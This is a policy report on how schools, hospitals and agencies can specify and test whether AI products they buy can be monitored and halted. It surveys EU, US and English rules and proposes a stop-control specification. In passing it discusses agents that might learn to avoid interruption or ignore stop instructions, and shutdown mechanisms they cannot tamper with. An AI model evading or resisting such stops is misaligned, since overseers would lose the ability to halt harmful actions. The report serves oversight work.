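# Buying AI products that can be monitored and stopped: what schools, hospitals and public agencies can specify and verify

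## What it means to be able to stop an AI product, and why buyers find it hard to check

Schools, hospitals and public agencies buy most of their AI products from private companies and often cannot inspect the software. A school district might, for example, buy a tutoring agent for its middle schools. An agent is an AI product that takes a series of actions in other systems, such as sending messages or changing records, with little step-by-step instruction. This one would set practice work, write to students and their parents, and enter marks in the gradebook. If it started telling parents that their children had failed assignments nobody set, the district would need to know whether its staff could see what the agent was doing and stop it.

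The agent in this example is imaginary, but a real product has similar reach. Instructure, which makes the course-management system Canvas, sells schools and universities an agent that acts on a user's behalf through more than 500 of the system's programming interfaces, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent for Canvas*. A user types one request and the agent carries out the steps, which can involve messages to students, assignments, extensions and grades.

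A product is monitorable if the buyer can see what it is doing soon enough, and in enough detail, to decide whether to stop it. It is interruptible if an authorised person can halt all or part of it promptly without the halt itself causing harm. The idea of interruptibility comes from machine-learning theory. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how to ensure that a system trained by rewards does not learn to avoid or seek a human's press of the "big red button". It proves that some standard learning methods already meet this requirement and that others need only a simple change to do so. Buyers mean something broader, because a school district's agent could meet the requirement and still go on writing to parents if nobody in the district has a button, or if pressing it leaves three hundred messages in a queue still to be sent.

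### A switch is not the same as a right

A stop control is the technical means of halting the product, such as a button, a setting, a revoked credential or a blocked connection. A suspension right is the legal entitlement to stop using or paying for the product. A contract can provide either without the other, and a buyer with a generous suspension right can easily assume that a working stop control exists.

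If the tutoring agent runs on the servers of the vendor (the company that signed the contract with the district) and only the vendor's engineers can halt it, the district has to phone the vendor to exercise its right to stop the agent. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities and heard of one city that had trouble reaching its vendor and then learned that its contract allowed at most five support calls.

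Conversely, a buyer may be able to turn a product off but have no right to end the contract early. Canvas administrators can turn off the IgniteAI Agent on a settings page, as Instructure's *How do I enable and disable the IgniteAI Agent as an admin* explains. But a buyer with that kind of control may still owe the fee for the rest of the term. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) reports an average term of seven years in a set of more than 600 state AI contracts. An official who has to pay either way has a reason to leave a doubtful product running.

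School districts sometimes need to stop products that are already in use. Los Angeles, the second-largest US school system, restricted all students from using AI tools for the 2026–27 school year while it reviewed its policies (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*). Such a ban takes effect only when someone can switch off each product it covers.

### From the first fault to the restored service

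For a halt to do any good, six things have to happen in order:

1. Someone notices the fault.
2. Someone with the authority to halt the product decides to do it.
3. The order reaches the product.
4. In-flight actions end. These are actions that the product has begun or queued when the order comes, such as a message about to go out.
5. The product and the service around it reach a safe state, meaning the condition they must be in after a halt, including who or what takes over the work.
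6. The service resumes, or something else replaces it.

Two quantities measure how well a stop worked. Stop time runs from the halt order to the product's last action. Exposure is the number of actions the product takes from the start of a fault until it stops. Suppose a tutoring agent starts sending three wrong messages a minute at 9:00. A teacher notices at 10:30, an administrator orders a halt at 11:00, and the last queued message goes out at 11:20. The stop time is 20 minutes, and the exposure is 3 × (90 + 30 + 20), or 420 messages.

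A perfect stop control, with a stop time of zero, would have saved only 60 of them. Had the teacher noticed after ten minutes instead of ninety, with every later delay unchanged, the figure would have been 180. For a product that works steadily, then, most of the exposure can build up before anyone touches the switch, and a buyer who bargains hard over the button and ignores monitoring has worked on the smaller number. (For an agent that can delete a thousand records in a second, the sum comes out differently.)

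Between 2013 and 2015, the automated fraud-detection system at Michigan's unemployment agency, MiDAS, wrongly accused more than 34,000 people. The contract had no terms on bias testing or independent auditing. Kim and Kesari argue that such terms could have led to the fault being found before it did so much damage.

Whether a person who notices a problem can decide to stop the agent depends mostly on who has permission. Turning off the Canvas agent takes a specific administrator's permission, so a teacher who spots a bad message has to find someone else. Such limits are reasonable, because a tutoring agent that any student could shut down would be useless. Orseau and Armstrong also wanted their systems to be interruptible only in the ways the designers had specified, not by anyone at any time. The limits do cause delay, which the district can shorten by naming a deputy for every hour the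 agent runs.

The safe state is easy to overlook because switching a product off sounds safe. In Orseau and Armstrong's account, an interrupted robot follows a substitute set of instructions, which might make it step back from a cliff instead of freezing. A halted tutoring agent could leave half a class with marks and half without, and a teacher would have to sort that out. The problem is worse in a hospital. If a product that ranks patients' messages by urgency stops, urgent messages will still arrive among the others, and the halt is safe only if nurses are there to read them. The buyer also can't count on the vendor's help with the last step. Los Angeles paid $3 million for a chatbot from AllHere, which later filed for bankruptcy, according to Stateline's *Schools spend billions on AI* (2026).

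### Who holds the switches

AI vendors nearly always depend on upstream providers, which usually have no contract with the buyer. The Canvas agent, for example, runs on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for AI models, according to Constellation Research's *Instructure launches IgniteAI Agent for Canvas, builds on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). A school that uses it therefore depends on Instructure, Amazon, and whichever company developed the model. Each layer has its own way of halting the product, but each way leaves some part of the system unaffected.

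| Layer | Switches it typically holds | What may carry on regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | An administrator's setting, a revoked credential, a block on its own network | Work already queued on the vendor's servers |
| Vendor | Disabling the product for one customer or for all | Messages and changes that have already reached other systems |
| Model developer | Cutting off the vendor's access, or withdrawing the model | Parts of the product that no longer need the model, such as a queue of finished messages |
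| Cloud host | Suspending the vendor's account or servers | Anything the vendor runs elsewhere |

The upstream switches affect many buyers at once. If a model developer cuts off the vendor, the tutoring agent stops in every district, whether or not any district wanted that, and the district in trouble has no standing to ask for the cutoff. In practice, the buyer can rely only on its own switches and whatever the vendor has agreed to do.

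The buyer's own switches also differ in how much they depend on the vendor. An administrator's setting works only if the vendor's software responds to it. Revoking a credential works without the vendor if the agent reaches the district's records from outside, through a login the district controls. If the agent and the records system belong to the same company, as with Canvas, the district may have no separate login to revoke. Chicago's schools began blocking unapproved AI products from their network in December 2025, Stateline reported. A network block keeps students from reaching a product at school, but it doesn't stop an agent from messaging parents from a server somewhere else. None of these controls has to be all-or-nothing. A graduated switch might let the agent keep drafting messages while a teacher decides which ones go out.

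### How the product gets in

How much of this a buyer can negotiate depends on the route by which it buys.

In a traditional tender, the buyer publishes what it needs, vendors send proposals, and a committee scores them. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, evaluators gave each vendor 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then invited their top three for a live demonstration. A tender gives the buyer its best chance of getting a stop control, because the buyer can make it one of the scoring criteria and then write it into the contract.

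Under a framework agreement, which Americans call cooperative purchasing or "piggybacking", one public body negotiates the terms and others buy on the same terms. More than four in five of the state AI contracts in Kim and Kesari's data came through a single such program, NASPO ValuePoint. This saves work and can give buyers more bargaining power, but if the lead state forgets a clause, every buyer's contract lacks it. Kim and Kesari also sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in Utah, California and Florida. They classed 77% as standard boilerplate and 5.3% as transparency terms, such as audit rights and reporting duties, which is their closest category to monitorability.

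Buyers often don't negotiate the terms of cheap products. Below a price threshold, an employee can pay with a government purchasing card, or pay nothing, and accept the vendor's standard online terms. An IT director told Johnson and colleagues that his department had trouble finding out about such purchases before they were made. In another interview, a procurement director explained the thresholds as a way to sort risk by dollar value. That makes much more sense for office furniture than for an agent, because the harm an agent can do depends on which systems it can reach and hardly at all on its price.

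Free pilots raise the same difficulty and add a deadline. Instructure offered its agent free until 30 June 2026. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Canvas IgniteAI* records that free access to premium Canvas AI features for US institutions ended a month later and that paid tiers followed. A pilot is still the least disruptive time to test the stop control, because nobody depends on the product yet. Sumner County in Tennessee first ran an AI reading tool for five days in one sixth-grade classroom, where stopping it would have caused almost no disruption. It then ran the tool in half of its sixth-grade classrooms before deciding to keep it.

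Buyers sometimes acquire AI without deciding to. Eslami, Heidari and colleagues (2025) warn in *Procuring Public-Sector AI* that vendors may add AI features, without a government's knowledge, to software it already owns. They advise buyers to demand notice and a way to opt out. In San Diego, the school board approved a broad contract with the publisher Houghton Mifflin that included an AI tool. The board approved it without discussion, alongside more than 70 other items, and no one on the board seemed to know about the tool, according to CalMatters' *California’s two biggest school districts botched AI deals*.

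The largest dispute of this kind concerns Google. *Google will cut off search access for students* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company switched on its Gemini chatbot for many school students who use Google Classroom. Previously, Google had allowed it only for students aged 18 or older. After an outcry, the company announced on 3 November that its AI tools and Google Search would be off by default for school accounts from early 2027, and that administrators could turn them on. Because Search now has AI built into it, a school that refuses AI also loses Search.

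Google's off switch for AI in Search also takes away the search engine, so many schools will hesitate to use it. *Google Says Schools Can't Have Search Without AI* (Rubin) reports that some education nonprofits think Google has finally provided the off switch districts had asked for, but explained it badly. They are right that it is a real stop control, and off by default is the safer setting. Fairfax County in Virginia had already built a browser plug-in that hides the AI answers, and a Michigan district published a similar tool, warning that Google frequently changes its search page. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reports that pushback from district leaders and policymakers was still growing on 1 December.

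### Why the buyer knows less

Much of the gap arises because buyers don't ask for the information. Johnson and colleagues found that vendors did not report basic facts about their systems unless the city requested them, and that staff in cities without AI standards were often unsure what to request. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor. *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a similar problem in schools, where thousands of districts negotiate separately with experienced sellers, often without the expertise to judge claims about accuracy or security.

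Secrecy is part of why buyers find AI products hard to check. An Idaho agency refused to disclose the formula it used to allocate benefits, claiming it was the vendor's trade secret. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disclosure or Marketing?* that buyers end up relying largely on what vendors tell them, including in disclosure forms that vendors often treat as marketing.

Vendors, like buyers, don't know everything an AI product will do. Programmers wrote the rules of older software by hand and could, at least in principle, say how it would behave. A modern AI model derives its rules from data, and Eslami and colleagues note that even its makers cannot fully predict or control the result. A vendor that rents its model from another company knows less still. An honest salesperson may be unable to say how the tutoring agent will respond to a new kind of message.

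Stopping is easier to check than most things about an AI product. A district can order a halt, start a clock and count the messages that still go out, all without understanding the model. It can make this an acceptance test, which the product must pass before the buyer accepts delivery or pays. Monitorability is harder to check, because the district may see only the vendor's log, where an action left out looks the same as one that never happened. The buyer has to secure tests of both before it signs. The cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had to sign contracts before they could use systems behind vendors' paywalls, and several employees regretted the terms only after the product was running and the harm had surfaced.

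## What the rules for agencies, schools and hospitals already require

The law mostly doesn't require tests of monitoring and stopping before a contract is signed, which leaves buyers who want such tests in a weaker position. Nearly all the main rules and guidelines for agencies, schools and hospitals call for some monitoring. Only the European Union's AI Act explicitly calls for a stop button, and that part of the Act does not apply until December 2027. Neither the Act nor the main American and British texts specify how quickly a system must stop or how to test the stop control.

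The texts also differ in legal force. An EU regulation binds the companies and buyers it names. A White House memorandum binds federal officials, but it binds a vendor only when a buyer writes its requirements into the contract. Guidance binds nobody, though a buyer can make compliance with it a condition of the contract, and a vendor that already advertises its compliance will find it awkward to refuse.

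### The EU's stop button

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems in fields such as education, employment and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas. A tutoring agent that marked pupils' work would probably count, because the Act lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes, but a chatbot that only answered questions about term dates would not.

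The Act divides the duties between a "provider", which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a "deployer", which uses it. In most purchases these are the vendor and the buyer.

Article 14, on human oversight, places obligations on the vendor. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "duly monitor its operation" and detect anomalies. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". This is close to a legal definition of interruptibility because it covers both the halt and the system's condition afterwards.

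A vendor could argue that it doesn't have to build in a stop button. The overseers need these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the vendor can argue that its product poses too little risk to need one. They must be able to intervene *or* interrupt, and a screen for rejecting individual outputs is arguably a way to intervene. The vendor can also choose between building an oversight measure into the product, "when technically feasible", and identifying one for the buyer to carry out. On a generous reading, a line in the manual telling the hospital to block the product on its own network might be enough. A regulator could well reject all of these arguments, but they remain unsettled because the article has yet to take effect.

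The Act does not specify how quickly a stop button must work, although it gives figures for other requirements. Article 14 itself requires at least two competent people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. Article 26 gives the police 48 hours to seek authorisation for some searches and requires buyers to keep logs for at least six months. A vendor proves compliance through a separate procedure called a conformity assessment, which vendors of most stand-alone systems carry out themselves.

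The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a buyer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to monitor the system by following the vendor's instructions. If the buyer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must tell the vendor or distributor and the national regulator without undue delay, and it "shall suspend the use of that system".

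Buyers of a high-risk product will therefore have a duty, as well as a right, to suspend its use, and a school without its own stop control would depend on the vendor to do so. This is probably a European buyer's best argument in a negotiation, because a vendor that refuses to supply a stop control leaves its customer at risk of breaking the law.

Buyers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". This weakens the rule when a product runs on the vendor's servers, because the logs are usually stored there too. A buyer that wants to check what an agent did therefore needs a contract term giving it a copy of the logs.

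Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that date the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in education.
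- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act as passed in 2024 put medical devices in this group.

Some products may have longer to comply, because the Act has a grace period for systems already on the market. Cuatrecasas notes that the amendment clarified the scope of this grace period. A buyer should ask the vendor to state in writing which date it thinks applies to the product.

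The delay matters less than it seems for a buyer signing a long contract. A school that signs a three-year contract for a marking tool in December 2026 will probably spend about two of those years under Article 26, which includes a duty to suspend use. The school therefore has good reason to make sure before signing that it will be able to suspend the tool, and the EU's model contract clauses offer some wording to start from.

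### What US federal agencies must do

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued two memoranda on AI on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Both are binding on most federal agencies but not on states, school districts or private hospitals, though those buyers are free to copy the wording.

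Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, describe the memoranda as setting minimum practices that agencies must have in place before they use AI. They trace these practices to the Biden administration's memorandum, its earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and a decade of advocacy before that. The basic approach has therefore survived a change of president. But the 2025 memoranda replaced two from 2024, and a later administration could replace these just as quickly.

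Most of the demanding rules in M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it diagnoses patients, decides eligibility for benefits or detects fraud against government services. Michigan's MiDAS was used to detect such fraud, but the memorandum would not have covered it because it belonged to a state.

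Agencies must test high-impact AI before launch and keep monitoring it afterward, in a way designed to detect "unforeseen circumstances" and changes to the system. When an agency cannot see a vendor's code, model or data, OMB tells it to query the product and observe the outputs, or to give the vendor test data and obtain the results. Each agency must also write an impact assessment, have it reviewed by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system, and get a signature from the person who accepts the risk.

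Two provisions deal with stopping an AI system. Under the first, an agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality" if a high-impact use does not comply with the minimum practices. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following those practices. This requirement binds the agency but does not help it if it has no working stop control. The second provision requires the AI to have "an appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm", but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". OMB does not define a fail-safe. A stop button would presumably count, and an automatic handover to human staff might too.

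Even these rules have exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice after finding that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the officer certifies them, though the agency should still follow the practices where practicable. The pilot exemption lets agencies skip the checks when a stop test is easiest to run, though it is understandable because a pilot does less harm if it goes wrong.

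The Office of Management and Budget's memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), matters more to a contracting officer. It covers contracts that result from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and renewals of older contracts after that date. Each contract must enable the agency to "regularly monitor and evaluate" the product's performance, risks and effectiveness. The memo gives quarterly and biannual as examples of "regularly".

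Quarterly reviews can catch a slow decline in accuracy, but they can't help anyone decide whether to stop an agent today. The tutoring agent described earlier sent three wrong messages a minute. Running continuously, it would send almost 390,000 in the 90 days between reviews. An agency can therefore meet M-25-22's monitoring requirements with a product that provides little of the monitoring needed to decide when to stop it.

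The memorandum is much stronger on how agencies should verify a product. An agency that evaluates a product independently must use data it has defined itself. The vendor should not be able to see this data, which should resemble what the product handles in real use. The vendor must give the agency the access and time it needs for the evaluation. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must supervise them closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce, if practicable. The contract must set out the vendor's own testing procedures and cannot forbid officials from sharing the results within the agency.

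These requirements all concern whether the product does its job well, and none of them requires anyone to order the product to stop and record what happens next. Still, an agency that has already secured access and time for an evaluation could add a stop test at little extra cost, and it would be strange for a vendor to allow the evaluation but resist the stop test.

Other useful terms are optional. OMB encourages agencies to require a vendor to return to the previous version when a new one performs badly. It also tells them to consider requiring vendors to give notice before adding new AI features, and to decide in advance, where feasible, what would lead them to retire a system.

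M-25-22 excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor that suggests text or corrects grammar, unless people use the product mainly for its AI. The exclusion keeps the paperwork manageable, but the memorandum may not cover AI added in an update to familiar office software.

The AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is not binding, but it lists outcomes that an organisation should aim for. One is having working mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use, and assigning responsibility for using those mechanisms. This is better wording for a stop requirement than either memorandum offers, because it more directly covers both the mechanism and the person responsible for it. NIST leaves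 the organisation to decide how quickly a system must stop and how to check that it has.

### Schools: watching the pupil more than the product

England has the most detailed text for schools. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets out product safety standards, first published on 22 January 2025 and last updated on 19 January 2026. It is guidance, mainly for companies that sell to schools and colleges, so a school cannot be in breach of it. The wording can mislead readers on this point because many sentences about products use the word "must".

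In its standards, the Department for Education expects products for learners to record prompts and responses, and to alert staff when a pupil seeks harmful content or discloses a possible safeguarding problem. The school must enter its safeguarding lead's contact details during setup, and high-risk alerts should reach that person "within an agreed timescale". Reports should make sense to non-expert staff. A school could copy much of this into a contract almost unchanged, but it would need to specify the timescale.

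But the monitoring the standards describe is mostly of pupils. A log of prompts and responses would record a child asking the tutoring agent about fractions, but not necessarily the agent entering a mark in the gradebook or sending a message to a parent. The standards list communication with parents as a possible administrative use of AI in schools, but they don't include administration among their examples when they describe monitoring. They fit a chatbot better than an agent, so a school buying an agent needs to ask for a log of actions as well.

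The standards include one way to stop a product, a time limit that learners cannot bypass. When a pupil reaches the limit, the product should end the session and block further use until a teacher or administrator resets it. Teachers can override the limit if they record a reason. This is more concrete than anything in the American memoranda, and a school could check it in a classroom in an afternoon. However, the limit only protects pupils from spending too long with the product. It would not help if the product went wrong ten minutes into a lesson, and the standards do not include a control that would let the school halt the product for everyone.

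Suppliers should test new versions "sufficiently" before release and provide evidence that their products meet the standards. The department recognises that some standards need action from companies further up the supply chain, but it makes the supplier that deals with the school responsible for assuring them. This helps a buyer that has no contract with the model developer, because a vendor that claims to meet the standards can't easily refer questions about stopping the product to the company that supplies its model.

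The guidance may gain more force. On 10 November 2026 the department opened a consultation on a certification scheme for education technology. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports that the plans cover AI tutoring tools and the systems that hold school records, and that products "will have to" meet safety standards. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) states the legal position more precisely. The department would run the scheme, and participation may become a legal requirement if uptake is low. For now, an English school has a good list of things to ask for, but no law obliges vendors to provide them.

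American schools have no national equivalent, and state rules tend to concern policies more than products. Ohio, for example, required every public school district to adopt a policy on the use of AI by 1 July 2026. A district could comply with a policy that covered plagiarism but not how to switch off an AI product.

### Hospitals: disclosure and safety cases

The Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include clinicians and companies, issued joint guidance on 17 September 2025. This guidance is the closest thing to a common standard for AI in US hospitals. It has seven elements, including governance, data security and ongoing quality monitoring, according to *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* in Becker's Hospital Review.

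Hospitals don't have to follow the Joint Commission and CHAI's guidance on AI, though a manager might assume they do because the Joint Commission accredits hospitals. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes the guidance as non-binding and voluntary, and CHAI says that hospitals can interpret the recommendations flexibly. The two bodies also planned more detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification programme, according to 24x7 Magazine.

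According to the commentary *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), the guidance mainly recommends that hospitals set up a committee to govern AI, validate each model on their own patients and workflows before using it, and keep monitoring for drift (a gradual change in performance), other declines and bias. The commentary also points out that the guidance leaves many details to each organisation. Local validation is valuable because a product that works well at a large teaching hospital may do badly at a small rural one. Validation would also be a good time to test whether the product can be stopped, but a stop control is not among the core recommendations.

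In a 2024 regulation known as HTI-1, the US health department required developers that want their health record systems certified to give users information about the predictive tools they supply with the software. From January 2025, a hospital using a certified system could look up what a tool is for, how the developer built and tested it, and how the developer checks that it remains valid. The software must also let designated users choose which tools to activate. This is close to an off switch, but the regulation sets no requirement for how a tool behaves when someone turns it off in the middle of a shift.

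In December 2025 the department proposed removing even these "model card" disclosure requirements, as part of a wider effort to cut regulation. A hospital should check the rule's current wording before relying on it. It should also use the contract to require the vendor to answer the same questions, so that the obligation remains if federal policy changes.

The Department of Veterans Affairs is a federal agency with its own large hospital system, so it must follow the OMB memoranda. An AI tool that helps diagnose a veteran there needs a fail-safe where practicable. The memoranda don't apply to private hospitals, which can buy the same tool without one.

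The National Health Service in England has a clinical safety standard, DCB0160, that is binding on health organisations that deploy IT systems, including AI products. The organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough to use in that setting. After launch, the organisation must collect and review safety concerns. A companion standard, DCB0129, places similar duties on the manufacturer.

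DCB0160 makes a buyer think about the safe state, but it has no general requirement for a stop control. NHS bodies wrote it before anyone was selling AI agents to hospitals. For the message-ranking product described earlier, a hospital should list both "the ranking stops" and "the ranking is wrong and we can't turn it off" as hazards, and record how it will control each. If the vendor has no good answer to the second, the safety officer has a reason with some legal weight to withhold approval.

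### The texts compared

In the table, "proof" means any evidence about the product that someone must produce, whether or not it concerns stopping. No entry in that column requires a product to stop within a set time. The existing time limits apply to other things, such as how long to keep logs or how often to review performance. A buyer who wants an agent to stop within two minutes will therefore have to choose and justify that figure without a rule to cite.

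| Sector | Text | Binding? | Requires monitoring? | Requires a stop control? | Requires proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, EU | AI Act, Article 14 | On vendors of high-risk AI, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, the product must allow it | Yes, a stop button or similar, "as appropriate and proportionate" | Through a separate conformity assessment |
| All three, EU | AI Act, Article 26 | On buyers, from the same dates | Yes | No, but the buyer must suspend use if there is a risk | Logs for six months, if the buyer controls them |
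| US federal agencies | M-25-21 | On agencies, since April 2025 | Yes, for high-impact AI | A fail-safe, "when practicable" | Testing before launch and a signed impact assessment |
| US federal agencies | M-25-22 | On agencies, for solicitations since 30 September 2025 | Yes, through the contract | Only through M-25-21; encourages returning to an earlier version | Evaluation, with the agency's own data if independent |
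| Any | NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | No | Recommended | Recommended | No |
| Schools, England | Department for Education standards (updated January 2026) | No | Recommended, mainly of pupils' use | Only a time limit on pupils' sessions | Suppliers should provide evidence |
| Schools, Ohio | State law on AI policies | On districts, since July 2026 | No | No | No |
| Hospitals, US | Joint Commission and CHAI guidance (2025) | No | Recommended | Not a core recommendation | Recommends validation on local patients |
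| Hospitals, US | HTI-1 (2024) | On developers of certified record systems; removal of the disclosure duties proposed in December 2025 | No, only disclosure of how the developer monitors | No, though users choose which tools to activate | Disclosure of how the developer tested the tool |
| Hospitals, England | DCB0160 | On NHS organisations | Yes, of safety concerns | Only if the hospital's hazard analysis calls for one | A written safety case |

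## Turning "human oversight" into a requirement that can be tested

A tender that asks for "appropriate human oversight" sets a requirement that almost no vendor could fail. One bidder might offer a dashboard that a manager looks at once a month, another a person who reads every output before it goes out, and both could truthfully say they comply. A buyer without engineers can write a better requirement by describing something anyone can observe, such as an AI agent that stops sending letters within five minutes of being told to stop.

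Buyers won't find the wording for this requirement in the law. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the forty gave a complete account of how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

Suppose a county benefits office is buying an agent that writes to claimants. It reads case files, drafts letters about payments, overpayments and missing documents, and sends 120 of them an hour through the office's mailing system. The office could replace "human oversight" with nine entries:

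| Field | Entry for the letter agent |
|---|---|
| What can be stopped | One type of letter, one caseworker's cases, the agent, or the whole product |
| Who may order it | The duty manager or a named deputy, one of whom is on shift whenever the agent runs; any caseworker may pause it for 30 minutes |
| By what means | A setting in the office's own account; if that fails, staff revoke the agent's login to the mailing system |
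| Stop time | No letter leaves more than 5 minutes after the order |
| In-flight actions | Unsent letters stay in a held queue until a person has read them |
| Safe state | Payments continue at their existing rates, and every case shows "sent", "held" or "not started" |
| Manual fallback | Two clerks write the letters that have legal deadlines, starting within an hour |
| Records kept | Who gave the order and when, the last letter to leave, and every letter since the fault began |
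| Who may restart | The duty manager, after a written explanation from the vendor; never the vendor alone |

### How much of the product to stop

If the agent has a single switch and only the overpayment letters are wrong, the manager has to hold back perhaps 114 good letters an hour to stop six bad ones, and a sensible manager will hesitate. A separate switch for overpayment letters lets the manager stop them without delaying the rest.

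The office has to ask for these divisions before it signs, because nobody can halt one part of a product separately unless its makers designed it to allow that. According to Perez, the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

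State governments are dealing with a smaller version of this problem. StateTech's *State and Local Security Leaders Share How They Handle Vendor AI Use* (2026) covers a panel held that August. Charles Rote, Maine's chief information security officer, described a simple request to vendors for a setting that turns AI off if a security issue arises. David Resler of GovRAMP, which vets cloud products for state and local governments, added that turning AI off isn't binary. Some products offer only on and off, while others let an administrator enable AI for one agency and disable it for another, or limit the data it can reach. StateTech's introduction calls the on/off model "already obsolete", which goes too far, since the panellists agreed that an off switch was still worth asking for. But they also told buyers to assume that every cloud service contains AI, in which case a single switch for all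 of it could remove functions that staff need.

A buyer can also ask for several ways to slow or stop an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers provide a series of steps, from throttling (slowing the agent down) to pausing, isolation and full termination. It leaves the organisation that uses the agent to decide when each step applies. This is reasonable because only the benefits office knows how much trouble a wrong letter causes. The office might throttle the agent when staff suspect an error and pause it after the first confirmed one.

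The specification should require a control that stops the whole system, even if the vendor also offers finer controls. Staff who are short of time should not have to work out which of many settings covers the problem.

### Who gives the order, and by what means

In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Anyone may press an escalator's red stop button, and its purpose is clear without training, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing it. He died ten days later. Perez uses the case to show how even the simplest stop can fail. An office takes a similar risk if it allows everyone to stop an AI system but makes no one responsible for doing so. The specification therefore needs to require a named person with that responsibility on every shift.

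If only one senior manager can stop the agent, staff will lose a lot of time trying to reach that manager. In the table, a caseworker who sees an odd letter can therefore pause the agent for 30 minutes, and the duty manager decides what happens next. For letters, at least, this is clearly better, because a needless pause delays 60 letters by half an hour, while waiting half an hour for the manager during a real fault means 60 letters go out that someone may have to retract.

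The order to stop should also reach the product by a route that doesn't depend on the agent obeying it. Typing "stop" into a chat window only gives the model more text to interpret. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's "reasoning loop" and that the agent cannot tamper with. A buyer can require that the stop control work even if the agent ignores every instruction. Revoking the agent's login to the mailing system meets this requirement, and the buyer can do it without the vendor's help.

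Perez has some evidence on which of these entries tends to be missing. Two language models separately coded some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and they found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where someone could have stopped the system but nobody did, the gap was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic or societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. This split is only rough, because deciding after the fact what might have stopped an incident involves a good deal of guesswork. Still, an agent that demands money from people who don't owe it causes economic harm, so both kinds of gap could apply, and the office would be unwise to settle who may stop the agent but leave the technical means of stopping it to the vendor.

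### Stop time and the letters in the queue

A requirement for how quickly a system must stop needs to specify a time limit and the events that start and end the measurement. If the vendor measures until its server acknowledges the stop order and the office measures until the last letter leaves, both can report honestly and still differ by an hour.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced in November 2026, describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The figure covers jobs on OpenAI's internal research infrastructure, not any product that a school or hospital can buy, so a buyer can't use it to predict how fast a vendor's product will stop. It is still a useful precedent, because a vendor will find it harder to argue that nobody can specify how quickly an AI system will stop.

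*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains the 35-second delay. Each time a job requests more output from a model, the system checks whether the job still has permission. Once a job is on the stop list, its next request fails unless a stored permission is still valid. The system stores recent permissions to save time, and an old one can remain valid for up to 35 seconds. A vendor that understands its own product should be able to explain the cause of its delay in similar detail.

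At 120 letters an hour, the agent writes about one letter in 35 seconds. But OpenAI measures the time until the model's output stops, while the office cares about whether letters are mailed. The agent may have put forty finished letters in a queue before anyone gave the order to stop.

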